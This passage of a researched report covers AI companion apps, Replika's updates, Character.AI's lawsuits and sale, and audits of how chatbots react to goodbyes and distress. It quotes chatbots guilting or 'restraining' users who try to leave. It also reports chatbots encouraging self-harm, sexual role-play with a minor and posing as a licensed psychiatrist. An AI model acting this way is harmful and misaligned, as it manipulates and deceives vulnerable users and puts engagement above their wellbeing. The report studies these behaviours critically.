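To test cause and effect, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it cold and led it to reject their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could restore the old version. The table gives the average mourning scores.

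| Imagined update | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Having the option to go back helped, but people still expected to mourn much more than if nothing had changed. The option made people whose companion hadn't changed slightly uneasy, perhaps because it suggested that something had.

Technical improvements could also increase mourning. In a further experiment with 302 people, mourning rose only slightly, from 13.9 to 21.4, when the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40.0 when the companion could talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them.

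In these experiments, participants only imagined a change in the relationship, so the results show that such a change can make people expect to mourn. The forum posts were reactions to a real event, but they can't show how much of the distress the update caused. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this, although they write in their abstract that the event "triggered" mourning and deteriorated mental health.

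### Why an update tests attachment better than usage figures

Usage figures don't show whether people return out of habit or attachment, because both bring people back every day. A commuter who takes the same bus every morning would score very high on retention, but wouldn't mourn that bus if the company sent a different one along the same route.

An update can take away the companion a user is attached to while leaving the chat service in place. After the February 2023 update, Replika was still available at any hour and still answered at once, so someone who only wanted to chat could carry on as before. People who grieved had lost a particular companion, and a replacement with the same name in the same app was not good enough.

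The comparison isn't perfect, because people who had subscribed for the sexual content lost what they had paid for. Free users who missed their companion's old personality are better evidence of attachment, as are reactions to updates that had nothing to do with sex. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes a December 2020 update that erased users' history with their companions, and reports that they responded with grief rather than annoyance. Around the same time, Luka moved some free features into the paid version. Laestadius and colleagues describe a user who cried themselves to sleep over losing the one friend who would not leave them.

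Usage could rise even when people are most upset. Daily posts on the Replika forums quadrupled after the 2023 update, and some were about getting around the new filter. Anyone who opened the app every evening to see if the old companion was back would have counted as an active user.

Forum posts can't show how many users were attached. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed posts from 3,784 people, a tiny fraction of the 2.5 million active users they cite, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. According to Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app* (2025), attachment leaves people vulnerable to grief when an update alters the persona, though it isn't a problem in itself.

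### Users who say Replika helped them

Many users credit Replika with making their lives better. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 users said they turned to it because they were lonely. One was alone in a hospital at the time. In Laestadius and colleagues' study, several Reddit users who had been suicidal said talking to Replika had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline".

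The largest of these studies, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,006 students using Replika. They were lonelier than typical students but still felt that they had a lot of social support. Without a comparison group of similar students who didn't use Replika, nobody can say whether the app contributed to their loneliness or their sense of support. About 30 of the students (3%) reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

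Those 30 reports matter even if the percentage is uncertain, because preventing even one suicide would be a large benefit. But people can't know how they would have felt without the app, and suicidal thoughts often pass. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, interprets the finding as a sign that chatbots help indirectly, by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions, rather than by intervening in a crisis.

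Surveys of current users also miss those who have left. Suppose that 1,000 people try a companion app and it helps 300 of them. By the time researchers send out a questionnaire, 80% of those 300 are still using the app, but only 10% of the other 700 are. The researchers can reach 240 people whom it helped and 70 whom it didn't, so they will find that it helps 77% of users, even though it helped only 30% of the people who tried it.

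Posts collected with search terms such as "suicidal" are likely to be biased in the other direction, because they overrepresent people in distress. The two kinds of study therefore don't contradict each other, but averaging their results wouldn't give the right answer. Randomized trials avoid the problem because researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot.

The timing of the studies may also explain part of the disagreement. Laestadius and colleagues point out that two earlier studies with mostly positive results used data from spring 2019, before Luka made Replika more immersive and began charging for features that had been free.

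### The Italian fine and Replika in 2026

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, Luka had failed to identify a valid legal basis for how it used personal data, including for developing its language model. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) adds that the app had lacked an age-verification system to keep children out. Luka almost certainly knew it had young users, because its own slide deck listed 20% of Replika's users as between 13 and 19.

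The Garante also opened an investigation into how Luka trained the model. The Garante's published decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), includes a note that a court challenge was pending. The case rested on data protection law. It covered what Luka did with intimate conversations and whether children could have them, but not whether adults might find it hard to stop talking to the chatbot.

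*KI-Companion-Apps 2026* reports that Replika has more than 40 million registered users and about 500,000 paying ones, but gives no source for these figures. As with XiaoIce's totals, the larger number may include people who have left, so the number of subscribers better indicates how many people value the app. The free version now covers about 100 messages. A subscription costs $79.99 a year and includes unlimited chat and the full memory, so Luka charges for the continuity that users mourned when updates removed it.

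Kuyda has also started Wabi, an assistant that joins group chats and helps people plan trips together. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported that she had opened it to the public.

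## Character.AI: role-play characters, long sessions and teenage users

Like Chai and unlike Replika, Character.AI offers a library of characters that its users write for one another. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Users set a character's name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish it for others to talk to (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). By December 2024, users had made millions of characters (KIOS, 2024, *Lawsuit*). Some imitated parents, girlfriends or therapists, and others represented ideas such as "unrequited love".

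### When users write the personas

Microsoft's team decided that XiaoIce should be 18 and affectionate. On Character.AI, so many people write characters that some characters will be clingy, and the platform only has to make those easy to find. Nobody has to predict that clinginess will hold people's attention.

This resembles Chai's best-of-N selection, but with whole personas instead of draft replies, and with N in the millions instead of four. Suppose one character in 10,000 keeps people talking twice as long as usual. A company that tried four personas would almost certainly miss such a character, but a library of a million would contain about a hundred of them, enough to fill the first pages of a list sorted by conversation length.

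The sort order matters a great deal, as three invented characters show.

| Character | People who try it in a day | Messages per person | Total messages | People who return the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra tutor | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 10% |
| Jealous girlfriend | 200 | 90 | 18,000 | 40% |
| Detective from a TV series | 600 | 25 | 15,000 | 50% |

The tutor ranks first if the platform sorts characters by number of users. The girlfriend ranks first by total messages, with a fifth as many users as the tutor, and the detective ranks first by return rate. The company has to choose a ranking, and that choice affects which characters people see, even if the company never writes one itself.

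It is unclear how Character.AI ranks its characters. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by a user who fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" after the platform recommended it. The post can't show whether the platform recommended the character because it kept people talking.

Many characters also already have fans. A fan of a television series may be in love with a character before ever chatting with it, whereas XiaoIce had to win its users over. Another Reddit user in the same study had grown attached to a TV character, then found chatbots that played him and began writing slow romances with him, which came to take up all their time and attention. Such companions can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the user. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters,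 and Character.AI said it had removed them, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

The person who writes a character controls only part of it. The company runs the language model that plays the role, and 404 Media reported complaints from users that characters they hadn't changed had become duller or needed more coaxing. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the company may also keep a public character active after its author deletes their account.

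### How many people use it, and for how long

In November 2025, Character.AI said it had more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform. It also said most of its core users belonged to Generations Z and Alpha, which include today's teenagers and people in their twenties.

Like CPS, that average leaves out people who stayed away, and it gives little information about the heaviest users. Ten people average 75 minutes if each spends 75 minutes, but also if nine spend 20 minutes and one spends nine and a half hours.

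The other published totals count different things. Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* gave more than 20 million registered accounts in late 2024, which would include people who had tried the app once. In January 2026, The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* gave more than 20 million monthly users. By October, Mint reported roughly 12 million active users, without saying whether that was per day, week or month. The company may have lost many users during 2026, or the last two figures may be based on different definitions.

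### What the chatbot learned from its users

Chai published its method for turning continued conversation into a reward. But it is unclear whether Character.AI trained its model on ratings, on swipes (requests for an alternative reply) or on whether users kept talking.

Two lawsuits against Character.AI include claims about its use of user data for training. Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of using the app, asked a court to stop the company from using his data to train its product, according to The Independent's *The disturbing messages shared between AI Chatbot and teen*. In a complaint quoted by Mondaq, the state of Kentucky accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model. These are allegations, and even if true, they don't show that the company trained the model for engagement.

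Suppose a character writes "Stay a little longer" and the user does. A model trained to imitate the transcript learns that characters sometimes write this, while a model rewarded for continued conversation learns to write it more often because the user stayed. Imitation can still favor long conversations if the company uses all its logs, as XiaoIce's database did.

### Features that may prolong use

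Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of a chatbot, looking for the features that users blamed. The entries were written between the launch of ChatGPT and April 2025. Many were about Character.AI, and some were about ChatGPT or other products. The researchers could assign 224 entries to a type: 125 described immersion in role-play, 86 attachment to a companion and 13 compulsive searching for information.

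Role-players most often blamed customization, which came up in 22 entries. Six mentioned the ability to keep several chats open. A user who has finished one story with a character can immediately start another version of it. Among people attached to a companion, 13 blamed its constant agreement. These counts include only features that users noticed, and unnoticed features can also prolong use.

Earlier research that Shen and colleagues cite also identifies notifications, instant replies and the unpredictability of the chatbot's replies. Unpredictability matters most where users can ask for an alternative reply, because the next one may be the best yet. Chai treated such requests as a sign of a bad reply. In role-play, retrying can also be part of the fun, so a high retry rate may mean that a user is annoyed or that they can't stop.

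The clearest example of pressure to stay is the message Character.AI shows when someone tries to delete their account. The 2025 version that Shen and colleagues quote warns that the user will lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One Reddit user found this manipulative and thought it was meant to upset children into changing their minds.

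A warning before permanent deletion is useful, but it doesn't have to mention love. Weam's *How to Delete Character.ai Account*, an undated tutorial, shows a message that mentions only the loss of characters, chats and activity, though it is unclear which wording came first. Someone had to write or approve the message about love because it is fixed text in the app's menus, so it is better evidence of intent than a character's tearful goodbye, which a language model could have picked up from fiction. The company could have run an A/B test of the two wordings to see whether the one about love kept more people from leaving.

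Some of the Reddit entries describe dependence as well as heavy use. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 63 reported that chatbot use interfered with other activities, and 45 reported failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. As with the Replika posts, the sample can't show how common such cases are.

### The allegations in Garcia v. Character Technologies

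Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and died by suicide ten months later. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. The account below is hers, and no court has tested it at trial.

According to the complaint, as The Independent describes it, Setzer became withdrawn within months, lost sleep and developed a "harmful dependency" on the app. He believed he was in love with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. It engaged in sexual role-play with him even after he gave his age. After he wrote about suicide, the chatbot brought it up again, and the company neither offered help nor alerted his parents. In his last conversation, he wrote that he could come home to the chatbot right away, and it encouraged him to.

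A lover's request to come home might be harmless in a fantasy story but could mean something else after earlier talk of suicide. A safety filter that checks one message at a time would detect only a romantic line, so protecting Setzer would have required a system that checked the whole conversation. Staying in character was part of the product's appeal, but it may have made the danger harder to detect in this case.

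Garcia's main legal argument was that the app's defective design made it unsafe for children and that the company had failed to warn them or their parents. A claim about one harmful sentence would have led straight to a dispute over free speech. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged in her complaint that the program "misrepresents itself as a real person". In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

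The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US First Amendment or, alternatively, that the app was a service and not a product, according to the case-brief publisher Quimbee. The second argument matters because under product liability law, a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous defect without proof that it was careless.

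### The 2025 ruling and the settlement

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

Conway treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas or expressions in it. In the order, quoted by Law360, she wrote that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let claims such as wrongful death proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

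The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. Futurism quotes her objection that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she did let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots write, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

Critics thought she had moved too quickly. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and says the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

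Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check (design) or a villain's threats in a story (expression), but harder to apply to a character that begs the user to stay. The plea consists of words, but if a company had trained its model to write such pleas because they lengthen sessions, the words would result from a design decision. A trial might have settled whether such pleas count as design or expression, and revealed internal records of what Character.AI measured and rewarded.

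In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public at the time. A court notice quoted in *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) requested a pause so that the parties could draft the final documents. Google had maintained that Character.AI was a separate company whose models it had no part in designing or managing.

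### Other families and state governments

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One of the children was nine when she first used the app, and her parents say it exposed her to sexual content. The other, a boy with autism, started using it at 15. His family's lawyers say that he became withdrawn and aggressive within six months, and that a chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself.

The boy also complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his phone use. It replied that it had "no hope" for them and that it could understand a little why some children kill their parents. In Futurism's *Google-Funded AI Coaxed a Troubled Teenager to Start Cutting Himself, Lawsuit Claims*, Meetali Jain, one of the families' lawyers, blames the chatbot's design. She argues that it imitates hesitant human speech and agrees with the user, so a teenager trusts it more than a parent who says no.

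A chatbot can behave like this without being told to defend screen time. If it tends to agree with users, it will side with an angry teenager against any rule, including one that would end the conversation. The company would not discuss the suit, but told KIOS that it had a separate model for teenagers, which made "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely. Such a model would address sexual material more directly than it would address a chatbot's habit of taking the user's side.

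On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that Character.AI designed its products to attract children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", as quoted in NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*.

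Kentucky released an unredacted version in October 2026, with conversations from 2025 in which chatbots insulted users and encouraged starvation and self-harm. The chats could have come from teenagers in distress or from adults testing the app, though the state says at least some of the users were children. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not get the app to repeat the behavior in an informal test, but the company had already added safety measures, so the test can't establish what the chatbots did in 2025. It is also unclear from the quoted chats whether the pursuit of engagement caused the behavior, since a cruel chatbot might just as easily drive people away.

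Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Role-play characters in general have this problem, because the realism that users want in a story can mislead someone who needs a psychiatrist and has to know at once that the character isn't one.

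### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company was also introducing age checks, and planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters instead. The company cited questions from regulators among its reasons for the ban.

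Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Two hours was well above the 70 to 80 minutes the average user spent on the platform. If teenagers' use was similar, the first limit would have affected only the heavier users, who were probably also the most likely to have trouble stopping.

The company had already tried milder measures before the ban, including notifications about time spent, a tool for parents and restrictions on romantic dialogue. Dataconomy, which describes these measures, reports that under-18 use declined noticeably after they were introduced. This decline came before the ban, so the ban did not cause it.

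The user totals published in 2026 can't show the ban's effect either. The January figure came out after the ban began, and Mint does not attribute any loss of users to the ban. Even a reliable drop in users wouldn't show whether teenagers had stopped using companions or moved to another app.

No one knows whether the ban made teenagers better off. Researchers could test this fairly by comparing people who had just turned 18, who could keep chatting, with people a few months younger, who could not. They could compare the two groups' sleep, mood and friendships before and after November 2025, and ask which other apps they used. They would also need to ask whether anyone had lied about their age, since that would make the comparison less reliable.

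### Bankruptcy and sale

Heavy use did not make Character.AI profitable. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which Mint attributes to the cost of computing power and of hiring AI specialists. With 12 million active users, it was losing about 70 cents per user per month.

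In December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app and business. It offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other benefits that brought the bid to about $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a technology license and certain other assets. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

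The buyer would also receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) presents this as a way for people to continue without interruption. The transfer could spare them the kind of loss that Replika's users mourned, but it would also give the buyer years of private conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the auction, partly out of concern about children's data. Under the terms of the sale, the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18.

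## Audits of companion apps: goodbyes and vulnerable conversations

A Reddit post can show that a chatbot begged someone to stay, but not how often this happens. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who had earlier studied Replika's 2023 update, worked with two colleagues to measure this by saying goodbye to companion apps many times and counting the manipulative farewells. These are replies to a goodbye that use guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user's exit.

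### How often the apps resisted a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, as they would to a person. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users in data from De Freitas's team explicitly said goodbye, and that on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. De Freitas points out that a goodbye lets the app detect that a user is about to leave while it can still respond.

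For the audit, a GPT model from OpenAI played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps: Replika, Chai, Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked at random from the popular characters shown on screen. The researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics.

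| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
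| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with at least one tactic, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish none. Excluding Flourish, 37% of replies were manipulative (374 of 1,000), which is the figure in the latest abstract. The first version of the abstract gave 43%. Excluding Chai as well produces that number (347 of 800), so the earlier figure may have covered only four apps, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. With all six apps included, the rate is 31%. These averages depend heavily on which apps the researchers chose, and none is weighted by usage.

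In what the abstract calls "1,200 real farewells", the apps' replies were real, but the user was a program that said goodbye after four messages. The audit therefore shows how the apps respond to a new user, and they may respond differently to someone who has confided in them for a year.

Some of the six tactics are also worse than others. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?" to a departing guest. A chatbot that claims to exist only for the user or pretends to hold the user by the arm is much harder to interpret as innocent. Those two tactics accounted for at most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or 13%.

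### What kept people writing

The team then tested whether the tactics work, in three experiments with 3,458 US adults in the final samples (the abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then saw a pop-up saying that their required time was over and chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned farewell, either a plain one wishing them a calm and peaceful day or one of five manipulative ones from the audit. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye.

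Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received 17 cents for each extra minute but weren't told this beforehand, so the money gave them no reason to stay. The table shows what the average participant did after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
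| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. The claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by "up to 14x" comes from the last row, where fear of missing out added 3.37 messages to a baseline of 0.23, or more than 14 times the baseline. The multiple is so large because at least three quarters of the participants wrote nothing more after a plain farewell, which kept the baseline low. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added three or four short messages and a little over 80 seconds.

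Part of the effect may also come from the control message, a wish for a peaceful day, which leaves nothing to answer. In the condition for fear of missing out, Jessie said it had one more thing to say before the participant left, and the participant had to write back to hear it. A friendly reply with an ordinary question, such as what the person had planned for tomorrow, might have kept some people too. The experiment had no such condition, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation open.

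To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked participants how angry, curious and guilty they had felt just after the reply, and how interested they had been in a pleasant chat. They then used mediation analysis to check whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who had more of that feeling wrote more. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, which suggests that people protested in short bursts. Curiosity explained part of the increase when the reply appealed to fear of missing out. It had the opposite effect after the claim that Jessie existed only for the user, perhaps because the neediness put people off.

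Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. The researchers had not expected people to feel much guilt 15 minutes after meeting Jessie. Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting their companion had often known it for far longer, so the result is weak evidence about them.

The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person offered to talk again after eight in the evening, although the chatbot, Jessie, had just "grabbed" them by the arm. Others wrote "weirdo..." or asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. All of these replies count as engagement if it is measured by the number of messages.

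A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the fear-of-missing-out hook with the plain farewell, after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The length of the chat made no difference. Participants rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100 after the hook and about 51 after the plain farewell, while enjoyment stayed near 57 after both. This is firmer evidence than the mediation analysis because the researchers controlled which reply people received, but they still could not control who felt curious. They also asked about feelings only after the chat, when people who had stayed might have described themselves as curious to explain why.

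### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from an invented company and read one goodbye with the chatbot's reply. They rated, on scales that ran to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it, among other things. The neutral reply this time was "Okay. That's all for now".

| Reply | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticize it to others |
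|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Replies that used emotional neglect or restraint also made people more inclined to hold the company legally liable and to think it deserved a lawsuit. Session length would not show this reaction, though retention might. The participants had no bond with the companion and reported only what they intended to do. Someone who depends on it may resent such a reply and still return the next evening.

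Fear of missing out lengthened conversations most and had no measurable downside, so even a company that tracked retention as carefully as session length might have no reason to remove it. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, participants rated every tactic as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though for fear of missing out this suspicion didn't lead to a wish to leave. Noticing may still help in the moment. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to stay out of curiosity.

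### How three chatbots respond to distress

A goodbye is one moment in a conversation, and a companion could handle it well yet fail a user who had been in distress for the previous hour. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied those earlier moments in about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI. They sorted each user message into one of five states:

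- distress with an outside cause, such as a death or a bad boss
- distress from within, such as anxiety or hopelessness
- a request for help with a personal problem
- a strong belief about the world
- none of these

The researchers sorted the chatbots' replies into seven categories, including advice, follow-up questions, expressions of care, agreement with a belief, and one that combined pushback, setting boundaries and referral to outside help. Google's Gemini labeled the replies, and two of the researchers checked 300 exchanges by hand. Gemini agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but it found only about a third of the replies they had put in the pushback category. The study therefore understates how often the chatbots pushed back or referred people elsewhere.

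The aim was to estimate each chatbot's policy, the probability π(a | s) that it gives reply type a when the user is in state s. The team used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behavior and looks for a reward under which it would make sense. In the version that Chu and colleagues chose,

π(a | s) ∝ exp Q*(s, a),

where Q* is the estimated value of a reply, counting both its immediate reward and what tends to follow it. If a follow-up question has a Q* one point higher than advice, the chatbot asks such questions e¹ times as often, or about 2.7 times. Overall, these estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of how often each reply followed each state. They did better in rare states, where counts are unreliable.

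When users disclosed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 gave advice 30 percentage points more often than Replika and 25 points more often than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, which it did 22 points more often than Character.AI. Character.AI's replies had no dominant type, but that may only reflect differences among its characters, since the transcripts came from 112 of them. When users asked for help, all three chatbots usually gave advice.

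The chatbots account for only part of these differences between sets of conversations. Real users donated the 47 Replika and 98 Character.AI transcripts, choosing what to share. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people chatted once a week for four weeks. People who donated chats with a virtual friend probably raised different troubles, or raised them differently, than paid volunteers on a schedule. The researchers make the same point more cautiously.

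Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as good for people in distress, because the questions encourage them to think a problem through instead of brooding on it. De Freitas's team counted questions as pressure when they came after a goodbye. Both judgments can be right, because a question like "What happened then?" helps someone who wants to talk but hinders someone who wants to sleep. A reward for continued conversation is the same in both cases.

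Only the GPT-4.1 data covered several weeks. When users expressed distress from within, the model's rate of follow-up questions fell by about 8 points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The rate of responses that set boundaries, made referrals or pushed back rose by almost 4 points a week, but only 8% of these responses pushed back against what the user had said. Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement from people in distress. Users' messages did not become noticeably more or less distressed over the four weeks, so a change in the users doesn't easily explain the pattern. But the chatbot kept a memory of earlier sessions, and it may have asked fewer questions because it already had more information about the users.

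The team also compared types of users. People with more signs of depression, anxiety and loneliness got fewer follow-up questions from GPT-4.1 about distress with an outside cause, but more questions from Replika about distress from within. Replika gave more advice to users with a strong bond to it. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Only five of the 518 they could test passed their strictest check, and all five concerned the subject of the conversation rather than the user's psychology.

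### Did training for engagement cause the tactics?

Chu and colleagues warn against assuming that the reward inferred by this method is the one the company used in training. If a companion asks a question whenever its user is sad, the method will infer a reward for asking questions, whether the companion learned the habit from a reward for long sessions, follows an instruction to show interest, or copies how sympathetic people talk. The cause of manipulative farewells is similarly unclear, and De Freitas's team left it for future research.

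The cause of a reply may not matter when deciding whether it is a dark pattern. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) uses a definition that covers any design that benefits its maker at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Anyone trying to stop such replies still has to consider the cause, because changing the reward won't help if the replies come from a sentence in the instructions.

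Training a chatbot with a reward for continued conversation would favor every tactic in the first experiment, since each drew more messages than a plain farewell. It might also favor other behavior. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long conversations and found that the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who flirt with a chatbot may simply have more time for it, but a reward model learns from correlations and so could still favor these behaviors.

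A company can tell its model how to behave in a system prompt, a text that users don't see. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), developers train language models to give this text priority over what the user says. One line asking a character to be sad when the user leaves could be enough to make it pressure the user to stay. On apps with user-written characters, the line might come from the character's author, who wanted a jealous girlfriend and wasn't trying to lengthen sessions. People used such pressure long before chatbots. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) mentions confirmshaming, in which a menu is worded to make the user's choice seem disappointing, and Character.AI's message about "the love that we shared" is a similar tactic.

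Chatbots may delay goodbyes because they learn from human writing, in which people are often slow to leave. De Freitas remarks that a person might say goodbye ten times before going. XiaoIce's "But I am not sleepy yet" shows that a chatbot can delay a goodbye without being trained to, and a character who seizes the user's arm could be imitating a romance novel.

Two findings in the audit hint that training was not the main cause. If training had selected strongly for continued conversation, the most effective tactic would probably be the most common. In the experiment, fear of missing out drew more than twice as many messages as any other tactic, yet it appeared in only 16% of manipulative replies. Emotional neglect, the least effective tactic, appeared in 21%. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five, although it has documented its training for longer sessions better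 than any other company in the audit.

Neither clue is conclusive. Guilt may work better on attached users than it did on people who had just met Jessie, and training can only strengthen habits the model already shows occasionally. The researchers accessed Chai through a programming interface, which may not have used the same models or characters as the app. Chai's rate of 13.5% could also be higher than it would have been without the training, and we can't tell by comparing it with Replika's.

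A company could separate the causes by saying goodbye to four versions of its own chatbot. Suppose that it found these invented rates of manipulative farewells:

| | Before engagement training | After engagement training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 10% | 15% |
| The company's usual instructions | 20% | 50% |

The 10% would be due to imitation, since nobody had rewarded the model for long sessions or told it to be clingy. If the instructions alone added 10 points and the training alone added 5, but together they added 40, then the instructions would have introduced a habit that the training amplified, and removing either would help a great deal. Under best-of-N selection, the company could more simply check whether the drafts that the reward model picks after a goodbye are clingier than the ones it rejects.

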